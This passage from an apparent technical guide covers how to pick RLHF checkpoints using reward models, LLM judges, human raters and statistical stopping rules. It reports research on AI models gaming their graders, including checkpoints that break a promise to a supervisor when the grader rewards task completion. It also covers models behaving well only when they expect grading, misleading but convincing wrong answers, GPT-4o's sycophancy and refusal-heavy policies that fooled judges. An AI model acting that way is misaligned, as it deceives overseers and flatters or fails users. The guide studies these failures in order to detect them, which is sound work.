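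Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, also found that more accurate judges don't always produce better policies. Training on judges' ratings from 0 to 10 produced a better policy than training on true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the ratings were not consistently more accurate. But the advantage was clearest when gpt-oss-20b supplied the reward. The final grader was gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family, so errors shared by the two models may explain part of the advantage.

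The experiment by Liu and colleagues is harsher than ordinary checkpoint selection. Their reasoning judges were trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, so the policies were in effect training against a copy of the gold judge. Without this imitation training, the gold score fell as usual. Policies trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge also declined under the gold judge, though less severely. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, but it comes from the same developer as the gold judge, so the benchmark result doesn't show whether a judge from another developer would have failed too. The two Qwen policies did less well on the benchmark.

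### When judges stay accurate

Judges can remain reliable after reinforcement learning if the task leaves little room for persuasion. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained models to answer factual questions with a single name or phrase. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, saw the correct answer and decided whether the response matched it. The same judge supplied the training reward, so the researchers checked for reward hacking by comparing its verdicts with human labels on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. They also tested five other judges:

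| Judge | Agreement with people before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 96% |

With 100 answers per stage, a change of six points could be chance, so it is safer to assume that agreement held. The judges' errors are more informative. Before and after training, every disagreement was a judge rejecting an answer that people had marked correct, and no judge accepted a wrong one. If Qwen2.5-72B had been open to exploitation, it should have begun to accept wrong answers. However, only 36 of the later answers were wrong, so a judge that accepts up to about 8% of wrong answers could still have accepted none of them.

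These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, whose judges read long responses to open-ended requests and had no correct answer to compare them with. They suggest including some prompts with known answers in the test set and showing those answers to the judge. If accuracy on these prompts falls while the overall win rate rises, that would be a strong warning.

### Policies that adapt to the grader

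A judge can assess every response correctly and still give a misleading win rate if the policy behaves differently when it expects grading. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found signs of this behavior in four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused OpenAI o3 training run with no safety training.

Two copies of each checkpoint were fine-tuned on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the automatic grader rewarded a certain coding style and that users preferred the opposite, and the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The difference between the copies' code shows whose preference the model follows. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more, both over users' and over that of OpenAI's leadership. When the documents gave users and leadership opposite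 preferences, the balance changed comparatively little during training, so later checkpoints weren't simply responding more to whatever the documents contained. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then faced a task that it could complete only by using it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

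Højmark and colleagues conclude that high scores on alignment evaluations may stop separating well-behaved models from models that behave well only when they expect grading. Win rates could have the same problem if the judge's prompts and criteria resemble the training grader's, because a late checkpoint may then behave better in the test than in ordinary use. The evidence is indirect, since the experiments used coding tasks and didn't measure win rates. Still, it's a good reason to draw test prompts from real conversations, remove any mention of scoring, and have the judge consider things that users care about and the training grader ignored.

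### Checking the judge

Reading responses is the simplest check, and a handful would have been enough in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Rarer exploits take more reading. If an exploit appears in 5% of responses, a random sample of 30 will miss it 21% of the time, and a sample of 60 about 5% of the time. It also helps to read responses to prompts on which the checkpoint has only recently started to win, and to form an opinion before looking at the judge's verdict.

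A second judge should be substantially different from the first. GPT-4.1 compared pairs of responses while the gold judge scored them one at a time, but the same policy misled both. A judge from another developer is a better choice, and a second reward model or a simple program provides a different kind of evidence. A program that counted refusals would have caught the broken Llama policy immediately.

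The third check is to compare the judge's verdicts with human preferences on a small set of pairs from the run itself. Leaving ties aside, let s be the share of pairs on which the judge chooses the checkpoint when people do, and t the share on which it chooses the opponent when people do. If people prefer the checkpoint on a share p of prompts, the judge's win rate is

w = sp + (1 − t)(1 − p)

and solving for p gives the corrected win rate:

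p = (w + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

This works only if s and t describe the checkpoint in question, as an invented example shows:

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's win rate, w | 62% | 68% |
| Judge correct when people prefer the checkpoint, s | 80% | 80% |
| Judge correct when people prefer the opponent, t | 80% | 50% |
| Corrected win rate, p | 70% | 60% |

The late checkpoint has learned to write bad responses that the judge picks as winners, which lowers t. Someone who measured s and t only on the early checkpoint would compute a corrected rate of 80% for the late one and choose it. Each serious candidate therefore needs its own human labels. The correction also magnifies noise, because it divides by s + t − 1, which is only 0.3 for the late checkpoint.

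Simple agreement rates can be misleading. Norman and colleagues recommend Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is calculated as (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance). On MT-Bench, a set of human-labeled comparisons, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people 84.8% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.49. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but the chance rate they give for this benchmark, one third, would produce a kappa of 0.77. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, which the agreement figure leaves out and kappa seems to include. They also found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness, so a good result on one benchmark is weak evidence that a judge will do well on another task.

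Some methods bring judges closer to human labels. Soumik had judges compare answers in both orders, follow a rubric and reason step by step. This raised agreement on MT-Bench, with ties included, by 11.5 points to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to follow rubrics, ignore order, length and formatting, and give consistent verdicts. Its agreement with human labels rose from 69.6% to 76.8%, but it still reached 75.7% without the training stage aimed at those biases.

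Two researchers who labeled 400 pairs for Awuni and colleagues agreed on only 66.5% of them, so there is also a limit to the agreement one can expect from a judge. Neither Soumik nor the FairJudge experiments tested responses from a policy trained against a judge, so the gains may not carry over to late checkpoints.

A judge's ranking of the candidates matters more for choosing a checkpoint than its agreement with people on individual pairs. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60% of pairs, and those whose errors fell on pairs where one text was clearly better ranked the texts much worse. As with a second reward model, a practical test is to try the judge on checkpoints from an earlier run that people have already compared, including one that had clearly declined. If the judge prefers the declined checkpoint to a good one, its win rates shouldn't decide which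 checkpoint to choose from the current run.

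## Comparisons by human raters

A judge's win rate estimates what people would prefer. Human raters can state their preferences directly for the few checkpoints still in contention. Their answers come closer to the goal than any model's score, but raters also make consistent mistakes, and the reward model may have learned the same mistakes from human preference data.

### Running the comparison

A sensible shortlist has the checkpoint with the best score from the second reward model, the one with the best judge win rate, and one or two earlier checkpoints, going back as far as the point where the gap between the two reward models' scores began to widen. It should also include the reference model or the previous release as a common baseline. Raters see a prompt and two responses in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and choose the better response.

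Hiding the models' names may not be enough to prevent bias. Bai and colleagues tested a system that was slower than the model it was compared with, because it wrote several responses and showed only the best. To keep the delay from influencing raters, they displayed neither response until both were complete.

Instructions to raters have to define "better". *Learning to summarize from human feedback* defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveyed a Reddit post to somebody who couldn't read it, and listed six criteria in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence to matching the style. Before seeing the post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean, because ambiguities are easy to miss after reading the post. They then marked their preference on a nine-point scale of confidence.

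In a separate task, raters scored single summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A summary that included anything not in the post could get at most 5 for accuracy. Separate scores help compare checkpoints, because a late checkpoint may score higher on coverage but lower on accuracy.

Raters' standards can also shift during a project. To detect this, the researchers had raters compare the supervised model's summaries with human-written ones in most batches. The share of wins stayed roughly constant. Bai and colleagues' pool of workers changed during their project, and they suspect that its quality improved over time.

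Surprising results need checking by hand. When the summarization raters preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the published summaries, the researchers reviewed a sample of 143 judgments. In 20 of them, the raters had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher. Of those 20 published summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 added information that wasn't in the article, so the raters had good reasons for their preference.

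### How far raters agree

The summarization project trained its raters, gave them feedback and dropped the weakest. They still agreed with each other on only 72% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. If each rater independently picks the better summary with probability a, two raters agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

which is 72% when a is about 83%. A majority of three such raters would be right 92% of the time and would agree with an equally accurate researcher 78% of the time. In the project, taking the majority of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, close to this prediction.

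Independent rater errors pull a win rate toward 50%. If a checkpoint is better on 60% of prompts, raters who are right 83% of the time will give it a win rate of about 57%. The better checkpoint still comes out ahead, and more comparisons make the figure more precise. A bias that all raters share is more dangerous because, like an error shared by a whole ensemble, it can change which checkpoint wins. The summarization researchers designed their rater training partly in response to an earlier project, in which raters liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor.

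Bai and colleagues selected crowdworkers by the quality of their writing and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves. On about 320 comparisons, the researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. Agreement was higher in the summarization project, but the tasks were too different to attribute this to its rater training alone.

Experts also disagree with each other. The summarization researchers agreed on 73% of comparisons between outputs of a small supervised model, and on about 95% when they discussed the comparisons, though discussion can both correct mistakes and produce conformity. Experts are most valuable for judgments that require knowledge other raters lack, such as whether a program works.

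Raters may also agree less often when responses come from a well-trained policy. They agreed on 71% of pairs from the supervised 6.7-billion-parameter model and 60% of pairs from the version trained with RLHF. The standard errors are about 3 and 6 points, so some or all of the drop could be due to chance. Both responses in each pair came from the same model, which makes the choice harder than choosing between responses from two distant checkpoints.

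### Several checkpoints on one scale

With more than two candidates, it helps to combine all the comparisons into one score per checkpoint. Bai and colleagues used Elo scores, which come from chess:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E_A − E_B)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the scores multiplied by about 174. A lead of 100 points means a 64% win rate. The fitted scores are the ones that make the raters' actual choices most probable, so they maximize the sum, over all ordered pairs, of

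(number of times A beat B) · log P(A preferred to B)

At the maximum, each checkpoint's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons in which the worker was unsure. As with LLM judges, leaving out ties can make a small lead look larger.

A single score can hide a conflict between pairs. Here is an invented example with 100 comparisons per pair:

| Comparison | Raters' win rate | Win rate from fitted scores |
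|---|---|---|
| Middle checkpoint against reference model | 70% | 60% |
| Late checkpoint against reference model | 50% | 60% |
| Late checkpoint against middle checkpoint | 60% | 50% |

The middle and late checkpoints both have 110 wins, so both get an Elo score 70 points above the reference model. The tie is misleading because the late checkpoint beats the middle one directly but does no better than the model that training started from. Each difference between the columns is about twice the sampling error, enough to justify reading the responses and collecting more comparisons before choosing.

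Bai and colleagues also warn that long chains of comparisons can be unreliable. If A leads B by 2 on the reward model's scale, and B leads C by 2, A beats B about 88% of the time and B beats C equally often. The scale implies that A beats C 98% of the time, but the true figure may well be lower. Comparing the late candidates directly with the release they would replace avoids such a chain.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) reports Elo scores from both people and GPT-4 for models from three successive rounds of training. The table shows the last model's lead over the baseline, Alpaca-7B, with the win rate that each lead implies:

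| Quality | Lead according to people | Lead according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 364 (89%) | 245 (80%) |
| Harmlessness | 238 (80%) | 268 (82%) |

Human raters and GPT-4 both clearly preferred the last model to the baseline. But the human ratings showed the larger gain in helpfulness, and GPT-4's ratings showed the larger gain in harmlessness, so they could rank two checkpoints differently if one is more helpful and the other more harmless.

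### Human ratings while the reward climbs

In the summarization experiment from the first section, people's preference for the policies' summaries rose under light optimization and then fell. The policies came from separate PPO runs with different KL penalties, not from checkpoints of one run. The paper lists three policies trained against this reward model. Their penalties were 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, and they ended at KL distances of 3.8, 9.4 and 19. The heavily optimized policy that produced the misspelled pleas for help mentioned earlier was at about 250. The paper shows the size of the fall only in a graph.

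The project's final policies, trained against later reward models, stayed at KL distances of 18 and 14. Raters preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, and the larger policy's about 70% of the time. Those distances were evidently safe with the later reward models, but they don't show where the peak was for the earlier one.

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots from the same training run, which is closer to checkpoint selection. Each worker chatted with two snapshots at once. At every turn, both snapshots generated a response, the worker chose one, and the conversation continued from there, with each choice counting as one win for the chosen snapshot.

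The snapshots improved significantly over the run, but less than the reward model predicted. The difference in prompts mentioned earlier explains only part of this gap. To examine the rest, Bai and colleagues used the reward model to pick a winner in each pair the workers had seen, then calculated Elo scores from those picks. The result was much the same as when they used the reward model's average scores on the same conversations. The remaining gap therefore seems to come from the reward model picking different winners than people did, and not just from exaggerated margins.

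Snapshot ratings were also used to compare two training recipes. The two runs had the same settings and the same amount of preference data, about 44,000 comparisons, but one run's data included comparisons of responses from newer models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred that run's snapshots.

### What raters reward

Human raters can favor longer responses, even though their preference is often treated as the gold standard. The summarization policies learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 points. Length also explained about a third of the larger policy's advantage over the supervised model. In the test with improved summaries from the first section, people preferred the improved version 89% of the time when it was longer than the original and 76% when it was shorter. Some of that difference may reflect better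 quality, since adding a missing fact often helps more than cutting a word.

Raters may also favor responses that seem convincing without checking whether they are accurate. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. The reward model trained on such choices showed a similar weakness in one test, where it scored a detailed but inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". But the researchers had written that explanation themselves, so it was unlike the responses in the training data.

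*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training can make wrong answers more convincing. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. The researchers knew the correct answers and compared models from before and after RLHF. For programs, the training reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

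| Task and source of the reward | Change in share of answers approved | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After RLHF, the models' wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote.

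These figures are no longer good evidence about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. They fixed the bugs in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they leave open how often standard training has this effect and how large it is.

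Wen and colleagues measured how often raters approved wrong answers, using prompts with known answers. This is still worth copying because overall approval can rise when accuracy doesn't. Suppose half the answers are correct at each of two checkpoints, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones. If they approve 40% of the wrong answers at the first checkpoint and 60% at the second, overall approval rises from 60% to 70% with no change in accuracy.

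### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how positive user tests can outweigh a correct warning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tested many small training changes separately and combined the promising ones into a candidate model. The company then evaluated this model through automated tests of ability and behavior, safety tests, conversations with internal experts, and an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new model. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two responses, and patterns of use.

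Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, even though the results from automated tests and users were good. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, a risk OpenAI had discussed before. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users.

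OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it saw that the model was flattering users, encouraging their anger and supporting impulsive decisions. It changed the system prompt that night and later withdrew the update. Each training change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. A rating of one change doesn't carry over to a model that combines several, so the final candidate needs its own comparison.

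OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavior problems block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and A/B results were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its automated and A/B tests, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release.

OpenAI's account describes the stages of review but not how it chose a checkpoint within a training run. It gives no win rates, number of expert testers, size of the A/B test or rule for weighing conflicting results. Another team can adopt the stages, but can't learn how large a lead with users OpenAI required or how many saved versions it compared.

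### When people should decide

Human comparisons can show which of two checkpoints a particular group prefers on particular prompts and under particular conditions. A reward model or LLM judge can only predict this. If a judge prefers the late checkpoint but representative users consistently prefer the early one, the users' preference should take priority on tone, clarity and usefulness. Users may also notice a fault that none of the models detects, such as the unreasonable refusals that misled the judges in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

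Evaluators should use known answers and tests to check whether an answer is true or a program works before asking raters which response they prefer. A checkpoint that fails these checks should not return to the shortlist because people like its responses. Where no automatic check exists, experts need enough time to verify the claims, and they should judge correctness separately from preference.

Some harms also don't show in a single exchange. A person may enjoy flattering advice and regret following it later, so even careful raters can prefer the worse checkpoint in a blind comparison. Tests for flattery can help, as can longer conversations with experts who are free to report problems the rating form doesn't cover. If several experts independently find a checkpoint odd, the GPT-4o case is a good reason to delay the choice until someone has worked out why, even if that checkpoint has the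 highest win rate.

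## Turning noisy scores into a decision to stop

A win rate is measured on a limited number of prompts, and other prompts would have given a slightly different number, whether the verdicts come from a judge or from people. Checkpoints from the same run are often only a few points apart, so chance can decide which one scores highest. More comparisons reduce this noise, but they don't reduce a judge's bias.

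### How many comparisons a difference needs

The standard error of a win rate measures how far it typically lies from the value that an unlimited supply of similar prompts would give. For n independent comparisons and a win rate p, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 500 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so the measured rate is within about 4.4 points of the true one 95% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many comparisons.

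Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for working out the sample size in advance. For a win rate against a fixed opponent, it reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · v / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect and v is the variance of a single comparison, which is 0.25 near 50%. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is really there. Detecting a win rate of 55% against 50% takes about 780 comparisons, and detecting 52% takes about 4,900. A team with 500 comparisons can only count on finding differences of 6 points or more.

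Ties increase the number of prompts needed. If 40% of comparisons are ties and the checkpoint wins 55% of the rest, its win rate is only 53% when ties count as half a win, and distinguishing that from 50% takes about 1,300 prompts.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. Several questions about the same document, or one question in ten languages, provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied here, the standard error would be between 3.7 and 5.6 points instead of 2.2.

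### Comparing checkpoints on the same prompts

When two checkpoints face the same opponent, the relevant figure is the standard error of the difference between their win rates. With a separate set of 500 prompts for each checkpoint, it is 3.2 points. With the same 500 prompts for both, it is usually smaller, because both checkpoints tend to win on the easy prompts and lose on the hard ones, and this shared variation cancels when one subtracts. The standard error of the difference is

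√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · correlation)

where the correlation is between the two checkpoints' results on each prompt. A correlation of 0.5 brings the 3.2 points down to 2.2, and a correlation of 0.8 brings it down to 1.4.

The simplest way to compute this is to subtract the results prompt by prompt. Suppose a later checkpoint wins on 70 prompts where the earlier one lost, loses on 50 where the earlier one won, and gets the same result on the other 380. It leads by 4 points with a standard error of 2.2, so the lead is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. With separate prompt sets, the same lead would be 1.3 standard errors.

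Some of the remaining noise comes from the responses, since a checkpoint can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. Sampling several responses per prompt and averaging their scores reduces this noise. Suppose that a checkpoint's chance of winning varies evenly from 0% to 100% across prompts, and that the two checkpoints' chances have a correlation of 0.5. Miller's formula then gives a smallest detectable difference of 8.1 points for 500 prompts with one response each, and 5.1 points with four responses each. With unlimited responses it would still be 3.6 points, because the choice of prompts also adds noise. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, since that changes the behavior being measured.

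Averaging over neighboring checkpoints also reduces the noise in the responses. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses 500 software tasks to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. When compared task by task, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

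Wang also warns against judging noise by how jagged the training curve looks. Every checkpoint on the curve answers the same questions, so the jaggedness shows only the noise in the responses. A smooth curve could still look different with another set of questions.

### The bias of picking the best

If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the highest score will overstate that checkpoint's quality by about 1.5 standard errors on average, because choosing the top score favors lucky errors. With 500 comparisons each and a true win rate of 50%, the top checkpoint would score about 53.4% on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the overstatement as 1.03 standard errors for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

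Using the same prompts for every checkpoint also reduces the overstatement, because an unusually easy set of prompts raises all the scores together and doesn't favor any one checkpoint. If half of the error variance is shared, the part of the overstatement that comes from choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint falls from 3.4 to 2.4 points.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the bias on 14 public benchmarks by ranking models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The top model's score was off by 2.38 points on average. They also propose a correction for when there are no spare tasks:

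1. Draw a random sample of the tasks with replacement, smaller than the full set (268 of 500, for example).
2. Rank the models on the sample and record how far the winner's score there exceeds its score on all the tasks.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, average the excess and multiply it by the square root of the sample's share of the tasks.

Subtracting the result from the top score reduced the average error to 0.73 points. The same samples show how secure a lead is. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two models tied for first place, but each came first in only about 30% of the samples.

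The better remedy is a second set of prompts that nobody has used for selection. The team scores all the checkpoints on the main set, then compares the top two or three with the previous release on the second set. The luck that helped a checkpoint on the main set doesn't carry over to the second. If the team uses the second set to choose between two equally good finalists, the winner's score there will be too high by about 0.56 standard errors on average, so any published score should come from a third set.

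Reusing one set for many decisions makes the bias much larger. In Hu and Tang's experiments, language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored higher on a small test set. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 held-out questions, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points above. Scoring the first and current versions on 64 untouched questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Choosing on half of the test questions and confirming on the other half did not produce better final instructions, probably in part because each decision then had less data. An untouched set is therefore best used in addition to the main set, mainly to get an unbiased estimate of the gain.

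A small set of prompts can be enough when the checkpoints clearly differ. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) chose checkpoints using 64 prompts and tested them on 64 others. In 71 of 72 cases, the chosen checkpoint was also the best one when judged on a much larger sample of answers to the test prompts.

Separate prompts don't fix a bad scorer, however. *PragReST* (2026) used one fixed selection set for every checkpoint of a GRPO run and separate benchmarks for the final results, but its selection score was the training reward computed on new questions. That reward can keep rising during overoptimization.

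### Rules that wait for declines

A stopping rule has to work during the run, using only the scores so far. The usual rule sets a patience, which is the number of consecutive declines to wait for before stopping. A patience of two often stops runs by chance. If true quality is flat and the noise is independent, all orders of the scores are equally likely. Of the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten scores, 822,041 have no two declines in a row, according to sequence A049774 in the *On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences*. The rule therefore fires at least once in about 77% of flat runs with ten evaluations, and in 97% of those with twenty.

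A patience of three lowers the rate of false stops over ten evaluations to 23%, and a patience of four to 4%. But longer patience makes it easier to miss a real decline, because a single lucky score resets the count. The scores 62, 60, 61, 59, 60, 58 fall by four points without declining twice in a row.

A false alarm on a real plateau loses no quality, since later checkpoints would have been no better, and it saves compute. It does lose quality if the policy was still improving slowly or would have recovered from a dip. Suppose the true win rate rises by 1 point per evaluation, from 50% to 60%. With a standard error of 2.2 points, two declines in a row can easily happen, and a run that stops at 54% misses the last 6 points. Stopping too late usually loses more quality than stopping too early by the same factor in distance, but that is a poor reason to use a stopping rule that noise can easily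 trigger.

Smoothing the scores doesn't help this rule. If each score is replaced with the average of the last three, the rule still gives a false alarm in about 77% of flat runs with ten evaluations. Neighboring averages share two of their three scores, so the average falls whenever the newest score is lower than the one from three evaluations earlier, which happens half the time by chance. Smoothing is useful when the rule also requires a minimum drop, such as two standard errors of the difference between two averages that share no scores.

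Another kind of patience rule compares each score with the best so far and stops after a set number of evaluations without a new best. This catches the slow decline in the example above. On a flat run with ten evaluations and a patience of three, it stops 95% of the time. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop once progress ends, but the stop should not count as evidence that quality has fallen. The best score so far is probably a lucky one, so later checkpoints will tend to look worse even if they are equally good. Among ten equally good checkpoints, the highest and lowest scores are 3.1 standard errors apart on average, while a gap of 2.8 would be significant for two checkpoints chosen in advance. Before concluding that quality has declined, one should rescore the leading and latest checkpoints on fresh prompts.

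A change-point test uses the results on individual prompts to estimate when progress stopped. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, developed one for systems that repeatedly revise their own prompts or written instructions. Applied to checkpoints, it would let X be 1 on a prompt where the new checkpoint succeeds and the previous one failed, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The evidence that progress has stopped starts at 1, and each prompt multiplies it by

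1 + λ(ε − X)

where ε is the smallest average gain worth continuing for and λ sets how strongly each result counts. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.2, a gain multiplies the evidence by 0.802, a loss by 1.202 and no change by 1.002. If each new checkpoint gains 10 prompts out of 200 and loses 15, the evidence grows about 2.5-fold per evaluation and passes 20 at the fourth.

The test starts a new tally at every evaluation, so early progress can't mask a later stall, and it stops the run when any tally reaches a chosen limit. If the expected gain stays at ε or above, a limit of 20 gives an average of at least 20 evaluations before a false alarm. This guarantee assumes that results on different prompts are independent, given the history of the run. The test estimates that progress stopped at the evaluation where the largest tally began, and it returns the checkpoint from just before that evaluation.

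On a question-answering task, the test stopped after 4 of 40 planned rounds and returned the version from round 1. That version got 82.4% on unseen questions, compared with 82.0% for the version chosen after the full run. On a spreadsheet task where the score was still climbing, the test did not stop the run in any of its 16 rounds. On a math task, it stopped the run at round 8. If the run had continued, at round 16 the system would have adopted an instruction to answer "A" without reasoning, which raised the score because "A" was correct unusually often. Yin and colleagues point out that their test doesn't detect reward hacking and stopped this run only because progress had stalled. If a hack raised the score from the start, the test would count the increase as progress.

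### EvalStop and its simulated runs

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a patience of two on simulated RLHF runs. Its rule ends a run when the evaluation score falls twice in a row, keeps the best-scoring checkpoint and frees the GPUs for other users of a shared cluster.

The main simulation had 64 GPUs and 200 training jobs, 80% of them RLHF, with an evaluation after every 15% of training. By design, 60% of the RLHF runs peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then declined, while the other 40% kept improving. The researchers added random noise to the scores and hid from the rules which runs would decline. In the table, precision is the share of stopped runs that were of the declining kind, and recall is the share of declining runs that the rule stopped:

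| Rule | Precision | Recall | Improving runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalStop, two declines | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop at 50% or 65% of training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The training loss was a poor signal because the simulator made it level off at about the same time in both kinds of run. The fixed rules did badly because they didn't use the scores. Stopping at 50% ends every declining run before its peak but counts as perfect recall, so these measures don't show how good the saved checkpoint is.

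EvalStop's false-alarm rate is lower than the 77% above because its healthy runs kept improving, so two declines in a row were rare. Evaluating after every 15% of training gives about six evaluations per run, which would trigger the rule 52% of the time on a flat run, but the simulator had no flat RLHF runs.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the noise. The second column below gives the number of comparisons at which a win rate near 50% would be equally noisy:

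| Standard deviation of the noise | Equivalent comparisons | Precision | Recall | Improving runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 280 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 40 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 17 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

These results depend on the size of the simulated declines, which were between 0.10 and 0.30. A real decline of 3 points would be much harder to detect with the same number of comparisons.

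The rule stopped 127 jobs with a patience of one, 93 with two, 57 with three and 2 with four. Longer patience stopped fewer jobs because a run that peaks 55% to 75% of the way through has only two or three evaluations left at this spacing. Patience and spacing should therefore be set together. Evaluating every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned compute, compared with 10% at the default spacing and less than 1% when evaluating every 30%. Zhang and colleagues don't report false alarms for the different spacings, but more evaluations give the rule more chances to stop a run by mistake.

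None of these figures measures performance on real training runs. The researchers built a peak into each declining run and made the noise independent from one evaluation to the next, which suits a rule that looks for consecutive declines. They say that correlated noise would probably cause more false alarms and that the main missing check is a test on logs from real runs. The nearest evidence from real runs comes from an experiment in which Miao and colleagues stopped training when their outlier measure rose, but that experiment used a different signal.

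### A rule with a worst-case guarantee

All of these rules need evaluation scores. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that uses only the proxy reward and a limit on how wrong it can be. The paper represents each policy as a point in a high-dimensional space, based on how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The proxy reward and the true reward each have their own direction of fastest increase in this space. The smaller the angle between these directions, the better the proxy, and at an angle of zero the two rewards rank all policies identically.

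The rule needs an upper bound θ on this angle. Suppose the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The proxy reward then rises at cos φ times its fastest possible rate. The true reward's direction could be up to θ farther away, so the true reward is certain to rise only if φ + θ is below 90°, which is the same as cos φ > sin θ. Training should therefore stop when

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ · fastest possible rate

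With θ = 30°, this means stopping when the proxy reward rises at less than half its fastest rate. Early in training, the policy can move straight in the proxy's direction. Later it reaches limits, such as probabilities that can't go below zero, and has to turn away, so φ grows.

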